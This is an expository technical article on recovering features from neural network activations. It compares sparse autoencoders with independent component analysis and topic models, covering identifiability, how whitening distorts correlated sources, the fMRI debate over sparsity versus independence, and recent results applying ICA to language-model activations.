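# Lessons from correlated topic models and independent component analysis for decomposing neural network activations

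## What does it mean to split an activation into parts?

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token of text (a word or a piece of one) or each patch of an image. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, want to read an activation as a list of properties: the text is in French, the sentence is a question, the token belongs to a surname. They can rarely do this by reading the numbers one at a time, because a single number often responds to several unrelated properties, so they look for other ways to divide the vector. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

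Other fields faced the same task decades earlier. Engineers wanted to separate voices mixed together in a recording, which led to blind source separation and its best-known method, independent component analysis (ICA). Statisticians wanted to sort large collections of text by subject, which led to topic models. Both groups had trouble with hidden causes that tend to occur together, as do users of SAEs.

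### One equation for voices, documents and activations

All three tasks fit one linear equation:

x = As + noise

Here x is the observed data, and s lists the unknown strengths of the hidden causes, or sources. The mixing matrix A, also unknown, has one column aᵢ for each source i, which gives the direction in which that source enters the data. Written out, the model is x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + noise.

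In the textbook case, two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) models each microphone's recording as a weighted sum of the two speech signals, with weights that depend on each speaker's distance from the microphone. For simplicity, it leaves out echoes, delays and noise.

In a document, the sources are topics. A topic model ignores word order and treats a topic as a list of word frequencies. Suppose a 1,000-word document is 70% about cooking and 30% about travel, and that "oven" makes up 2% of the words in the cooking topic and 0.1% in the travel topic. The expected count of "oven" is 1,000 × (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001) = 14.3. The equation is exact only for expected counts. The actual count varies by chance around this value, and that variation acts as the noise. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and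 thresholding* (2023) writes the model in this "signal plus noise" form. Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints*, place topic models and ICA in one family of linear models, with ICA as the special case in which the sources are independent.

In a network, the sources are features, the properties that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an activation as the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Only the mapping from features to activation has to be linear, so a feature may be a complicated function of the input. Part of the motivation comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

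The equation is less well justified for networks than in the other two cases. Sound waves do add up at a microphone, but linearity in networks is a hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the claim that some concepts have linear directions. They also list counterexamples to the claim that all concepts do, and call linearity a useful approximation.

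### Why the data alone do not settle the parts

Anyone who knew A could solve for the voices with school algebra, but A and s are both unknown, and many pairs of them fit the data equally well.

In a mixing matrix from Hyvärinen and Oja, the first source has the column (2, 2) and the second has (3, 1). With strengths 3 and 1, the microphones record 3 × (2, 2) + 1 × (3, 1) = (9, 7). If we replace the second column with (5, 3), the sum of the two original columns, then strengths 2 and 1 give the same recording, because 2 × (2, 2) + 1 × (5, 3) = (9, 7). The new columns reproduce every possible recording exactly if we change the first strength from s₁ to s₁ − s₂ and leave the second as s₂, so collecting more recordings would not help us choose between the two decompositions. There are infinitely many such decompositions, because a mixing matrix A and strengths s satisfy As = (AM⁻¹)(Ms) for any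 invertible matrix M.

We can choose between the two accounts only by assuming something about A or s. If we assume that strengths are never negative, any recording in which the second source is stronger than the first rules out the second account, because s₁ − s₂ would be negative. But if the second source only ever occurs alongside a first source at least as strong, s₁ − s₂ is never negative, and the assumption doesn't rule out the second account even though it is false. Whether an assumption helps therefore depends on how the sources occur together.

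A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine A and s, apart from harmless changes. In ICA, the harmless changes are reordering the sources, shifting a source by a constant that an offset absorbs, and multiplying a source by some number while dividing its column by the same number (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). Forré also explains that the model is not identifiable if the sources are independent Gaussians with equal variance, because rotating them doesn't change the distribution of the data. ICA therefore assumes that the sources are independent and not Gaussian. Topic models need their own assumptions, since, as *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths* (2026) notes, their topic matrix is not identifiable without any.

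Identifiability concerns what the data must be like for a method to succeed "in principle", in the words of *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026). The method can still fail on a finite sample or stop at a poor solution. For networks, researchers also have no true features to compare against. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adopt a definition that researchers can test. Two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data from the same distribution should learn nearly the same directions and strengths, up to order and sign. If they disagree, at least one is wrong about the features. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because both can make the same mistake.

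### Uncorrelated, independent, rarely active together

Discussions of dependent sources often run these three ideas together, and methods that assume one of them may fail where another holds.

Two quantities are uncorrelated if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Independence is a much stronger condition, which requires that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. Formally, their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities: p(y₁, y₂) = p₁(y₁)p₂(y₂). Independent quantities with finite variance are uncorrelated, but the reverse does not always hold.

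Two variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent. Suppose a point moves at steady speed around a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, and let y₁ be its horizontal position and y₂ its vertical position. Each averages zero over a full turn. Their product is positive in two quarters of the circle and negative in the other two, so it also averages zero, and the two positions are uncorrelated. Yet they are dependent, because y₁² + y₂² = 1 at every moment. For example, when the point is at the far right, its height must be zero. The average of y₁²y₂² is 1/8, whereas independence would require 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A method that uses only the correlation between y₁ and y₂ cannot detect this dependence.

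The third idea concerns frequency. A source is sparse if it is absent most of the time, and two sparse sources will seldom be active together whether or not they have anything to do with each other. Consider pairs of features that are either on or off, each of them on for 1% of tokens:

| How the pair behaves | Tokens with both on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Never on together | none | −0.01 |
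| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Each is on for half of the other's tokens | 1 in 200 | 0.49 |

The features in the last pair are strongly correlated, but both are on in only one token out of 200. The features in the first pair are dependent, because whenever one is on the other is off, but their correlation is almost zero. Sparsity measures how often sources are active, not how they are related.

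### Merging and splitting

Merging means that one component, a unit returned by a decomposition method, carries parts of two or more sources. If two lamps share a switch, someone who measures the brightness around the room but cannot see the lamps will report one lamp with an oddly shaped glow. Similarly, the linear equation cannot separate two sources whose strengths always keep the same ratio. When the strengths are equal, for example, s₁a₁ + s₁a₂ = s₁(a₁ + a₂), which has the form of a single source. The theory of Nelson and colleagues therefore requires that no two directions always occur together. Sources that occur together often, but not always, are the interesting case because the data then contain evidence for two sources.

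Splitting, the opposite error, spreads one source over several components. A shop makes this error when it lists the same customer twice, once under her home address and once under her office address.

Real topic models often merge distinct concepts into one topic. In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) asked two experts to judge 148 topics from a model of 300,000 medical grant and journal abstracts. The experts rated 58 topics intermediate or bad, and found that 23 of these chained distinct concepts together through shared words. One such topic had "acids", "fatty" and "nucleic" as its top words, though fatty acids and nucleic acids are different subjects. Another bad topic combined "cortex", a brain region, with "fmri", a scanning technique, because the two often appear in the same abstracts. This co-occurrence also raised the topic's score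 on the paper's proposed automatic quality measure, which ranked it among the 20 best. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE also merges correlated features when it has fewer latents (its learned units) than there are features.

In the SAE literature, "feature splitting" means that one latent is replaced by several when researchers train a larger SAE. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to both senses of "bank" and is then replaced by one for investment banks and one for river banks. In the terms used here, that undoes a merge, whereas splitting divides a single feature between latents. Telling the two apart requires some idea of what the features are.

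### More features than dimensions

In classical ICA there are as many microphones as speakers, so the mixing matrix A is square and, once known, can usually be inverted to recover the sources. Topic models typically have far more words than topics, which makes recovery easier still. Networks may instead have more feature directions than the activation space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

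Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

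Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. The network can filter out some of this interference, and it seldom adds up because sparse features are seldom active together. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

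Barez and colleagues stress that the idea that large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. Researchers often take neurons that respond to unrelated things as a sign of superposition, but such neurons can also arise in networks with no more features than neurons.

If superposition does occur, knowing A is no longer enough to determine s. For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could come from the first two features together, from the third alone, or from all three at half strength. Finding the directions is the hard part of the classical problem, but superposition also makes it hard to tell which of them are active.

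Sparsity can make the explanation unique. If at most k sources can be active at once, two different explanations of the same activation use at most 2k columns of A between them. Both can fit only if some weighted sum of those columns, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The spark of A is the smallest number of columns for which this can happen, so if the spark exceeds 2k, the sparse explanation is unique. In the example the spark is 3, since (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = 0, so uniqueness holds only when at most one feature is active at a time.

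In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) extend this result to networks that learn to predict labels. They prove that the individual sources can be recovered from what the network has learned if the sources are sparse, the spark condition holds, and the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. In simulations that broke the last condition, where the labels depended on eight dimensions and the networks had fewer, the networks did better with a nonlinear representation than with a linear one, so x = As was no longer a good description.

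Nobody can check such conditions directly on a real network. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some sets of directions, two SAEs can use the same directions and reconstruct the data within the same error, but activate different latents for some inputs. A classical condition guards against this by requiring every group of k directions to be nearly perpendicular. A large SAE has far too many groups to test, so Nelson and colleagues test only the combinations of directions that occur in the data.

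### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is one practical way of estimating A and s together. It has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ is a simple cut-off, which in the basic version replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so D corresponds to the mixing matrix and f to the sources. There are many more latents than dimensions. For example, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs for a small language model roughly 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 or 160 active at a time.

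Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the m latents, weighted by λ. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the strengths, without making the latents any sparser. The penalty also lowers the strengths of latents that ought to be active. Some versions therefore penalise the number of active latents instead, as He and colleagues do. The Top-k version drops the penalty, keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

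Older sparse coding methods search for the best strengths separately for each data point, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. An SAE's encoder instead estimates the strengths in one pass, but Nelson and colleagues suspect that such a simple encoder often cannot find the solution that a full search would.

None of these versions contains a term for how latents relate to one another. Two active latents incur the same penalty whether they constantly appear together or never have before. In the two-dimensional example, rebuilding (1, 1) from latents along the two axes incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single latent of length 1 along the diagonal incurs about 1.41. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the loss is lower for the diagonal latent even when the network has two separate features.

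## How does independent component analysis treat dependent sources?

ICA resolves the ambiguity in x = As by assuming that the sources are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. The explanation below follows the classical case, in which A is square and invertible and there is no noise. ICA usually centres the data, whitens them, and then searches for the rotation that makes the outputs least Gaussian. Correlated sources cause problems at the whitening step.

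### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the average from each coordinate of the data. This loses nothing, because we can add the average back after estimating A.

Whitening is a linear transformation that leaves the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. One way is to find the perpendicular axes along which the cloud of data points is longest and shortest, then divide the coordinates along each axis by their standard deviation. This makes a long, thin cloud equally wide in all directions. Practitioners often drop the axes with the least variance at this stage, which also fixes the number of components.

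Whitening reduces the number of parameters left to estimate. Suppose the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1 (their scale is arbitrary). If the matrix B whitens the data, the whitened data are z = Bx = (BA)s, with covariance (BA)(BA)ᵀ. This covariance is the identity matrix, so BA must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A general n × n matrix has n² free parameters, but a rotation has only n(n − 1)/2, which in two dimensions is a single angle. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore describe whitening as solving half of the problem.

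Correlations alone cannot identify the sources. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that if one matrix whitens the data, the same matrix followed by any rotation whitens them too. Infinitely many sets of outputs are therefore uncorrelated, and choosing among them requires some other property of the sources.

### Why the outputs should not be Gaussian

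ICA uses the shape of the distributions to separate sources. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. An output that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that contains a single source.

Kurtosis is a simple measure of this. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. A Gaussian has kurtosis 0. Variables that usually stay near zero but sometimes take extreme values typically have positive kurtosis, and variables with a flat distribution have negative kurtosis. Suppose two independent sources each have kurtosis 3, and the output is y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. Its kurtosis is 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is 3 when θ is 0 or 90 degrees and falls to 1.5 at 45 degrees, where the sources contribute equally. Turning θ until the kurtosis peaks therefore recovers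 one of the sources.

Sparse sources have high kurtosis. For example, a source that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 97, by a formula that Forré gives for such variables.

Independent component analysis cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another, because rotating them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. It can still recover every source if only one is Gaussian, because the non-Gaussian sources fix every other direction in the whitened space and only one perpendicular direction remains. With two Gaussian sources, a plane remains, and any pair of perpendicular directions in it fits equally well.

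Pierre Comon turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1994. In Forré's version, suppose that A is square and invertible, and that the sources are mutually independent, not constant, and include at most one Gaussian. If another invertible matrix A′ with independent, non-constant sources produces the same centred data, then

A′ = APΛ,

where P only reorders the columns and Λ only rescales them or flips their signs. The independent sources are thus identifiable up to harmless changes. The theorem requires non-Gaussian sources, not sources with non-zero kurtosis. A variable that equals +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and 0 otherwise, has kurtosis 0 but is clearly not Gaussian. Comon's theorem covers such sources, although a search based on kurtosis would miss them.

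ICA can fail on a finite sample when the sources are nearly Gaussian. In *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (2014), Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg studied sources that follow a Gaussian distribution except for a small fraction β of draws from some other distribution. When β shrank faster than 1/√n as the number of samples n grew, the samples were not enough to distinguish the true mixing matrix from rotated alternatives at the usual statistical precision, even though the sources were non-Gaussian at every n.

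### The FastICA algorithm

Kurtosis is easy to compute but depends heavily on outliers. In a fourth power, a value of 10 counts 10,000 times as much as a value of 1. FastICA, one of the most widely used ICA algorithms, usually replaces the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly. For an output y = wᵀz, where w is a direction of length 1 in the whitened space, it maximises

J(w) = [E G(wᵀz) − E G(ν)]², with G(u) = log cosh u.

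E denotes an average and ν is a standard Gaussian variable. Under log cosh, a value of 10 counts only about 21 times as much as a value of 1. Because of the square, J increases whether the source becomes spikier or flatter than a Gaussian.

The algorithm starts from a random w and repeats two operations until the direction stops changing:

1. Replace w with E[z tanh(wᵀz)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] w.
2. Rescale w to length 1.

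Running this procedure several times could find the same source more than once. FastICA prevents that by making the directions perpendicular after every update, either one at a time or all together. Because the data are whitened, perpendicular directions give uncorrelated outputs.

J approximates negentropy, which is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as y minus the entropy of y. Hyvärinen and Oja show that when the outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, their mutual information equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Mutual information is zero only if the outputs are independent, so making uncorrelated outputs as non-Gaussian as possible also makes them as independent as possible. When no rotation gives independent outputs, the algorithm still returns the least Gaussian ones it can find, and its output doesn't show that the independence assumption has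 failed.

The independence assumption is easiest to defend when the sources are physically separate. Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment in which a volunteer wearing 122 magnetic brain sensors blinked, moved their eyes and bit down hard, with a digital watch placed a metre away. FastICA separated the heartbeat, blinks, eye movements and watch into different components. It also produced two components for the biting, seemingly from two sets of jaw muscles. Those muscles work at the same time, so ICA can separate sources even when they are somewhat dependent.

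### What whitening does to correlated sources

The argument that whitening leaves only a rotation to estimate holds only for uncorrelated sources. No rotation of the whitened data can recover correlated sources, because every rotation gives uncorrelated outputs.

Kessy and colleagues' results show how close uncorrelated outputs can come. They prove that exactly one whitening transformation gives outputs with the highest possible average correlation with the original variables. For that transformation, the correlations between outputs and originals form the square root of the originals' correlation matrix. For two sources with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so its square root has the entries

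(√1.5 + √0.5)/2 = 0.966 on the diagonal, and

(√1.5 − √0.5)/2 = 0.259 off the diagonal.

When two sources have a correlation of 0.5, even the best uncorrelated output has a correlation of only 0.966 with its own source. Its correlation with the other source is 0.259, while a perfect output's would be 0.5.

Geometry gives the same numbers. If we draw the sources as arrows whose angle has a cosine equal to their correlation, the arrows are 60 degrees apart. Uncorrelated outputs must be 90 degrees apart, so each arrow has to turn outwards by 15 degrees, and cos 15° = 0.966. The error grows with the correlation:

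| Correlation between the sources | Best output with its own source | Best output with the other source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.259 |
| 0.9 | 0.847 | 0.531 |

A correlation of 0.966 sounds harmless, but the output itself shows what has gone wrong. In the middle row, the first output is

y₁ = 1.115s₁ − 0.299s₂.

When only the second source is active, the first output is negative instead of zero. The estimated directions are also wrong. The first is 0.966a₁ + 0.259a₂, which includes part of the second source's direction. This is a mild form of merging, and more data would not remove it.

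ICA may do worse than this, because it selects the least Gaussian outputs rather than those closest to the sources. Suppose that s₂ = 0.5s₁ + 0.866e, where e is independent of s₁ and neither is Gaussian. The sources again have a correlation of 0.5, but now the data are a mixture of two independent variables, s₁ and e. ICA recovers those two, by Comon's theorem. The second output, e, has a correlation of only 0.866 with s₂ and none with s₁. How ICA fails depends on the whole joint distribution of the sources, not just their correlation.

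Hyvärinen and Oja note that the whitening constraint, which requires uncorrelated outputs, is a convenience that simplifies the computation. Some versions of ICA drop it and fit the model by maximum likelihood, using a density chosen in advance for each source. Forré shows that at a solution of such a version, a nonlinear function η of each output must be uncorrelated with every other output. Correlated sources usually violate that condition too. For instance, if the average of s₂ at a given value of s₁ is 0.5s₁, then the average of η(s₁)s₂ is half the average of η(s₁)s₁. The algorithm sets the average of η(s₁)s₁ to −1, so the average of η(s₁)s₂ is −0.5 when it should be 0, and the true sources are not a solution. Allowing for the correlation requires changing the model of the sources, for example by letting them depend on each other within groups.

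Whitening causes no problem for sources that are dependent but uncorrelated. It causes almost none for features that are each on for 1% of tokens and never on together, since their correlation is only −0.01. Whether ICA then finds them depends on the final rotation, and brain imaging researchers have disagreed about what makes that step succeed.

### Sparsity or independence: the dispute over brain imaging

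Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in many small volumes of the brain called voxels. Researchers model the recording as a sum of activity maps, each of which rises and falls over time. In the equation x = As, x is the series of readings from one voxel, the sources s are the values of the maps at that voxel, and each column of A is the time course of one map. ICA looks for maps that are independent of each other across voxels.

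The brain has no obvious reason to produce independent maps, yet ICA gives useful results. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most popular algorithms, InfoMax and a kurtosis-based version of FastICA, succeed because the maps are sparse. InfoMax is equivalent to maximum likelihood with an assumed density for the sources. By default, this density is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian.

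One study used brain recordings of people viewing pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes, in separate blocks. The categories produce heavily overlapping patterns in the brain region studied. FastICA and InfoMax both merged the categories into a single component that followed all eight blocks. When the researchers rearranged the recordings so that each contained only one category, the resulting maps identified the category with 82% accuracy for FastICA and 89% for InfoMax, compared with 96% for an earlier analysis without ICA. The algorithms could capture the fine detail of a pattern but could not separate overlapping patterns.

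#### The box simulations

To find out what the algorithms respond to, Daubechies and colleagues simulated two sources on a grid of 100 × 100 voxels. Each source had a rectangular active region, where its values varied around 2, and a background, where they varied around −1. The sources were independent or dependent depending on where the rectangles were placed. For the sources to be independent, a rectangle that covers 20% of the grid, for example, must also cover 20% of the other rectangle.

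In one setting, with rectangles covering 15% and 20% of the grid, both algorithms failed on independent sources. Moving one rectangle so that the two no longer overlapped made the sources dependent, and both algorithms then succeeded. A more flexible algorithm that learns the shape of each source's distribution separated the independent sources but did less well on the dependent ones.

The team then slid one rectangle gradually across the other, ran 99 random simulations at each position, and repeated this for three sizes. With small rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every position. With medium and large rectangles, FastICA did best when the sources were independent, while InfoMax succeeded only when the rectangles hardly overlapped. Size affected success much more than independence did, and Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity was the main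 factor.

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013), Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues replied that changing a rectangle's size changes more than sparsity. A source includes its background as well as its active region, so the rectangle's size affects the shape of the source's whole distribution. The medium and large rectangles gave distributions with two humps and a kurtosis close to zero. Such distributions give kurtosis-based FastICA little information for separating the sources, and InfoMax assumes a heavy-tailed distribution with one hump.

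They rebuilt the simulation with sources that were always independent, drawing values from the same distributions and mixing them with 100 different random matrices. They also added a very large rectangle, two further algorithms, and a score that is 0 for perfect separation and counts as good below 0.1:

| Active region | Kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax, heavy-tailed setting | InfoMax, flat setting | Flexible algorithm |
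|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The two algorithms in the dispute did best with the very large region, which is the least sparse of the four if sparsity means a small active region. InfoMax failed with the large region but succeeded when Calhoun and colleagues changed only the distribution it assumed. The original failures on independent sources therefore came from a mismatch between the assumed and actual distributions, and do not show that the algorithms are biased toward sparsity.

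The very large region is a weaker counterexample than it looks. When the active region fills most of the grid, the source usually stays near 2 and departs from it mainly in the small background, so it is sparse once the origin is shifted to 2. Calhoun and colleagues themselves point out that sparsity depends on where we place zero. If sparsity means rare departures from a typical value, it is hard to distinguish from the heavy-tailed shape that suits both algorithms.

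Their experiment also cannot show that the algorithms need independence, because it had no dependent sources. The sliding rectangles in the original paper are a better test, because moving a rectangle changes the dependence between sources without changing each source's distribution. FastICA favoured independence for medium and large regions. InfoMax did not, but the distribution it assumed was wrong in that case.

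Neither simulation is much evidence about strongly correlated sources. The sparse sources in the original paper were never strongly correlated, even when their regions overlapped heavily. If one of the two small rectangles lay entirely inside the other, the correlation between the sources would be only about 0.1, because most of their variation is independent background noise. Whitening does almost no damage when the correlation is that low.

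#### A cloud with two arms

Daubechies and colleagues also generated points that mostly lie along one of two slanted lines. For each point, they drew one source from a wide Gaussian and the other from a Gaussian a tenth as wide, choosing at random which source got the wide one. Both algorithms found the two lines. Since ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, they attributed this result to sparsity.

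However, Calhoun and colleagues showed that the sources in this example are not Gaussian. Each source is drawn sometimes from a wide Gaussian and sometimes from a narrow one, which gives its distribution a sharp peak and heavy tails. In their simulation, both sources had a kurtosis above the Gaussian value of 3, so ICA should be able to separate them.

Even with that correction, the example shows that ICA can recover some dependent sources when they are heavy-tailed and seldom large together. The sources are dependent because when one is large the other is probably small, yet both algorithms recovered them. They are also uncorrelated, so whitening does not interfere with recovering them.

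#### The checkerboard experiment

The strongest evidence for sparsity came from recordings of real brains. Daubechies and colleagues showed three volunteers two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disc. The wedges were separate, overlapped by 40 degrees, or overlapped by more. With a 40-degree overlap, the wedges are independent within the disc, because each covers a third of the disc and a third of the other wedge. Recordings made while each wedge was shown alone identified the voxels that should respond to it.

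The team ran ICA on the voxels that responded to the disc, on a larger region, and on the whole brain. Within the disc's voxels, the algorithms did marginally at best on the independent arrangement. In most cases they did better as the region grew. The added voxels, in which neither map was active, made the maps sparser but also made the independent pair dependent. If each map were simply on or off, the correlation between the two would rise from 0 towards 1/3.

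Calhoun and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but their objection to the box simulations applies here too, since adding inactive voxels also makes the maps more heavy-tailed. The scoring was also lenient, because it measured how well the maps picked out the right voxels, not whether their values were correct. At a correlation of 1/3, the closest uncorrelated output is about 1.05s₁ − 0.18s₂. With on-or-off maps, a suitable threshold on that output selects exactly the voxels of the first map, so this scoring would not detect the mixing. This may not matter for locating brain activity, but it does for reading the strength of a feature from a component.

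#### Why the answer matters

The evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper's title. Both algorithms look for outputs with particular non-Gaussian shapes, and sparse sources often have those shapes. Independence guarantees that the true sources are the right answer, but an algorithm can still fail to find them if it assumes the wrong distribution. Algorithms can also sometimes recover sources that are dependent.

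When features are correlated, the property a method relies on can affect whether it recovers them. Consider again two features that are each on for 1% of tokens, and for half of the tokens where the other is on. Their correlation is 0.49, so whitening turns the outputs by almost 15 degrees, however rare the features are. But each feature is off for half of the tokens where the other is on, so many activations lie along a single feature's direction. A method that looked for those directions and did not require uncorrelated outputs could in principle recover both features.

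Daubechies and colleagues recommended developing methods of that kind, and their argument leads to a familiar formula. Suppose that each source has a density proportional to exp(−α|s|), which is sharply peaked at zero, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². For a given A, the most probable sources are those that minimise

‖x − As‖² + 2σ²α(|s₁| + |s₂| + …).

This has the same form as the loss of a basic SAE, with λ = 2σ²α. It doesn't require uncorrelated outputs, but the model still assumes that the sources are independent, because the sum of separate penalties comes from multiplying their individual densities together. This assumption acts as a preference that the data can outweigh, whereas whitening rules out correlated outputs altogether.

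## Does independent component analysis work on language-model activations?

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied FastICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed vector. Many of the resulting axes had an obvious theme. Words such as "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" scored high on one axis, and "cars" and "ferrari" on another. The word "ferrari" also scored high on an axis for Italian things.

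Researchers compared ICA with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variance. For each axis, they added an unrelated word to the top five words and measured how clearly it stood out. ICA scored 1.57 and PCA 1.13, where higher is better.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also fitted ICA separately to embeddings for seven languages, then matched the axes. English axes for first names, ships, plants and meals had counterparts in the other languages, but the agreement was partial. When they used the matched axes to translate English words into five languages, the first guess was right 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a mapping trained on translation pairs. Axes from BERT, an early language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, also corresponded to the English axes.

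Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used ICA as a baseline for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. GPT-4 described what each ICA component or SAE latent responded to, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how strongly it would activate on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, SAE latents scored higher than ICA components overall, but the two were about equal in layer 4, and SAEs had little advantage in the last layer. ICA also scored higher than the other alternatives, including PCA, even though the team fit it on only about 4 million activations, fewer than they used for the SAEs, because it converged slowly.

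Cunningham and colleagues suggested that ICA did comparatively well because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. Components with higher kurtosis did tend to score better, but the correlation was weak (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in its table).

### Three repairs to FastICA

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that researchers underestimated ICA partly because standard software works poorly on language-model activations. They fitted ICA to three small models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they used one million activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Standard FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

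One cause is that a few tokens have extremely large activations. Variance depends on squared distances, so an activation 100 times longer than the others can count 10,000 times as much when the algorithm whitens the data. Liu and Han's first fix, row normalisation, divides each activation by its own length before centring and whitening.

The other cause is the stopping rule. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component's direction has almost stopped changing, so a few slow or oscillating components can fail a whole layer. The second repair accepts the layer if 95% of the components have settled, and flags the rest as unstable. These are the numbers of GPT-2 Small layers that passed:

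| Activations | All components must settle | 95% must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Normalised | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Normalisation alone accounts for six of the eight layers gained, and the more lenient rule adds the other two. Together, these two repairs also reduced the total number of iterations by 21.5%. For layers that still fail, the third repair halves the number of components and refits, repeating as needed down to a minimum of 16.

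ICA can converge on incorrect directions, because convergence means only that the directions have stopped changing. With normalisation, ICA converged for nine layers on just 1,000 activations, not many more than GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. With so little data, one or two unusual tokens can make a direction look strongly non-Gaussian.

Liu and Han have also released fitted components for Gemma 2 2B (*ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, 2026). They fitted the full 2,304 components in each of the 26 layers, using 50 iterations per layer. The release includes no convergence figures, and GPT-2 Small's layers needed about 230 iterations on average, so some of these components may not have converged.

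### Can people read the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Expert annotators studied the text where each component was strongest, proposed a label, and checked it against sentences written to test it. An ICA component can take positive or negative values, and the two signs can correspond to different things, so the annotators labelled only the sign with the strongest example.

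They found a label for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. For each of the 127, a second expert then wrote new test sentences, including near-identical ones that should not activate the component. This expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none.

In GPT-2 Small, one component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence beginning "Don't fight before dragon" and 0.2 on a matching sentence beginning "Don't leave before dinner". Another component responded to the word "after" but hardly at all to "when" in the same position.

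The audit gives good evidence that most converged components respond to something people can describe. It doesn't show that they are easier to describe than SAE latents, because Liu and Han did not audit SAE latents the same way. The second expert also saw the original label before testing it, which may have made agreement more likely.

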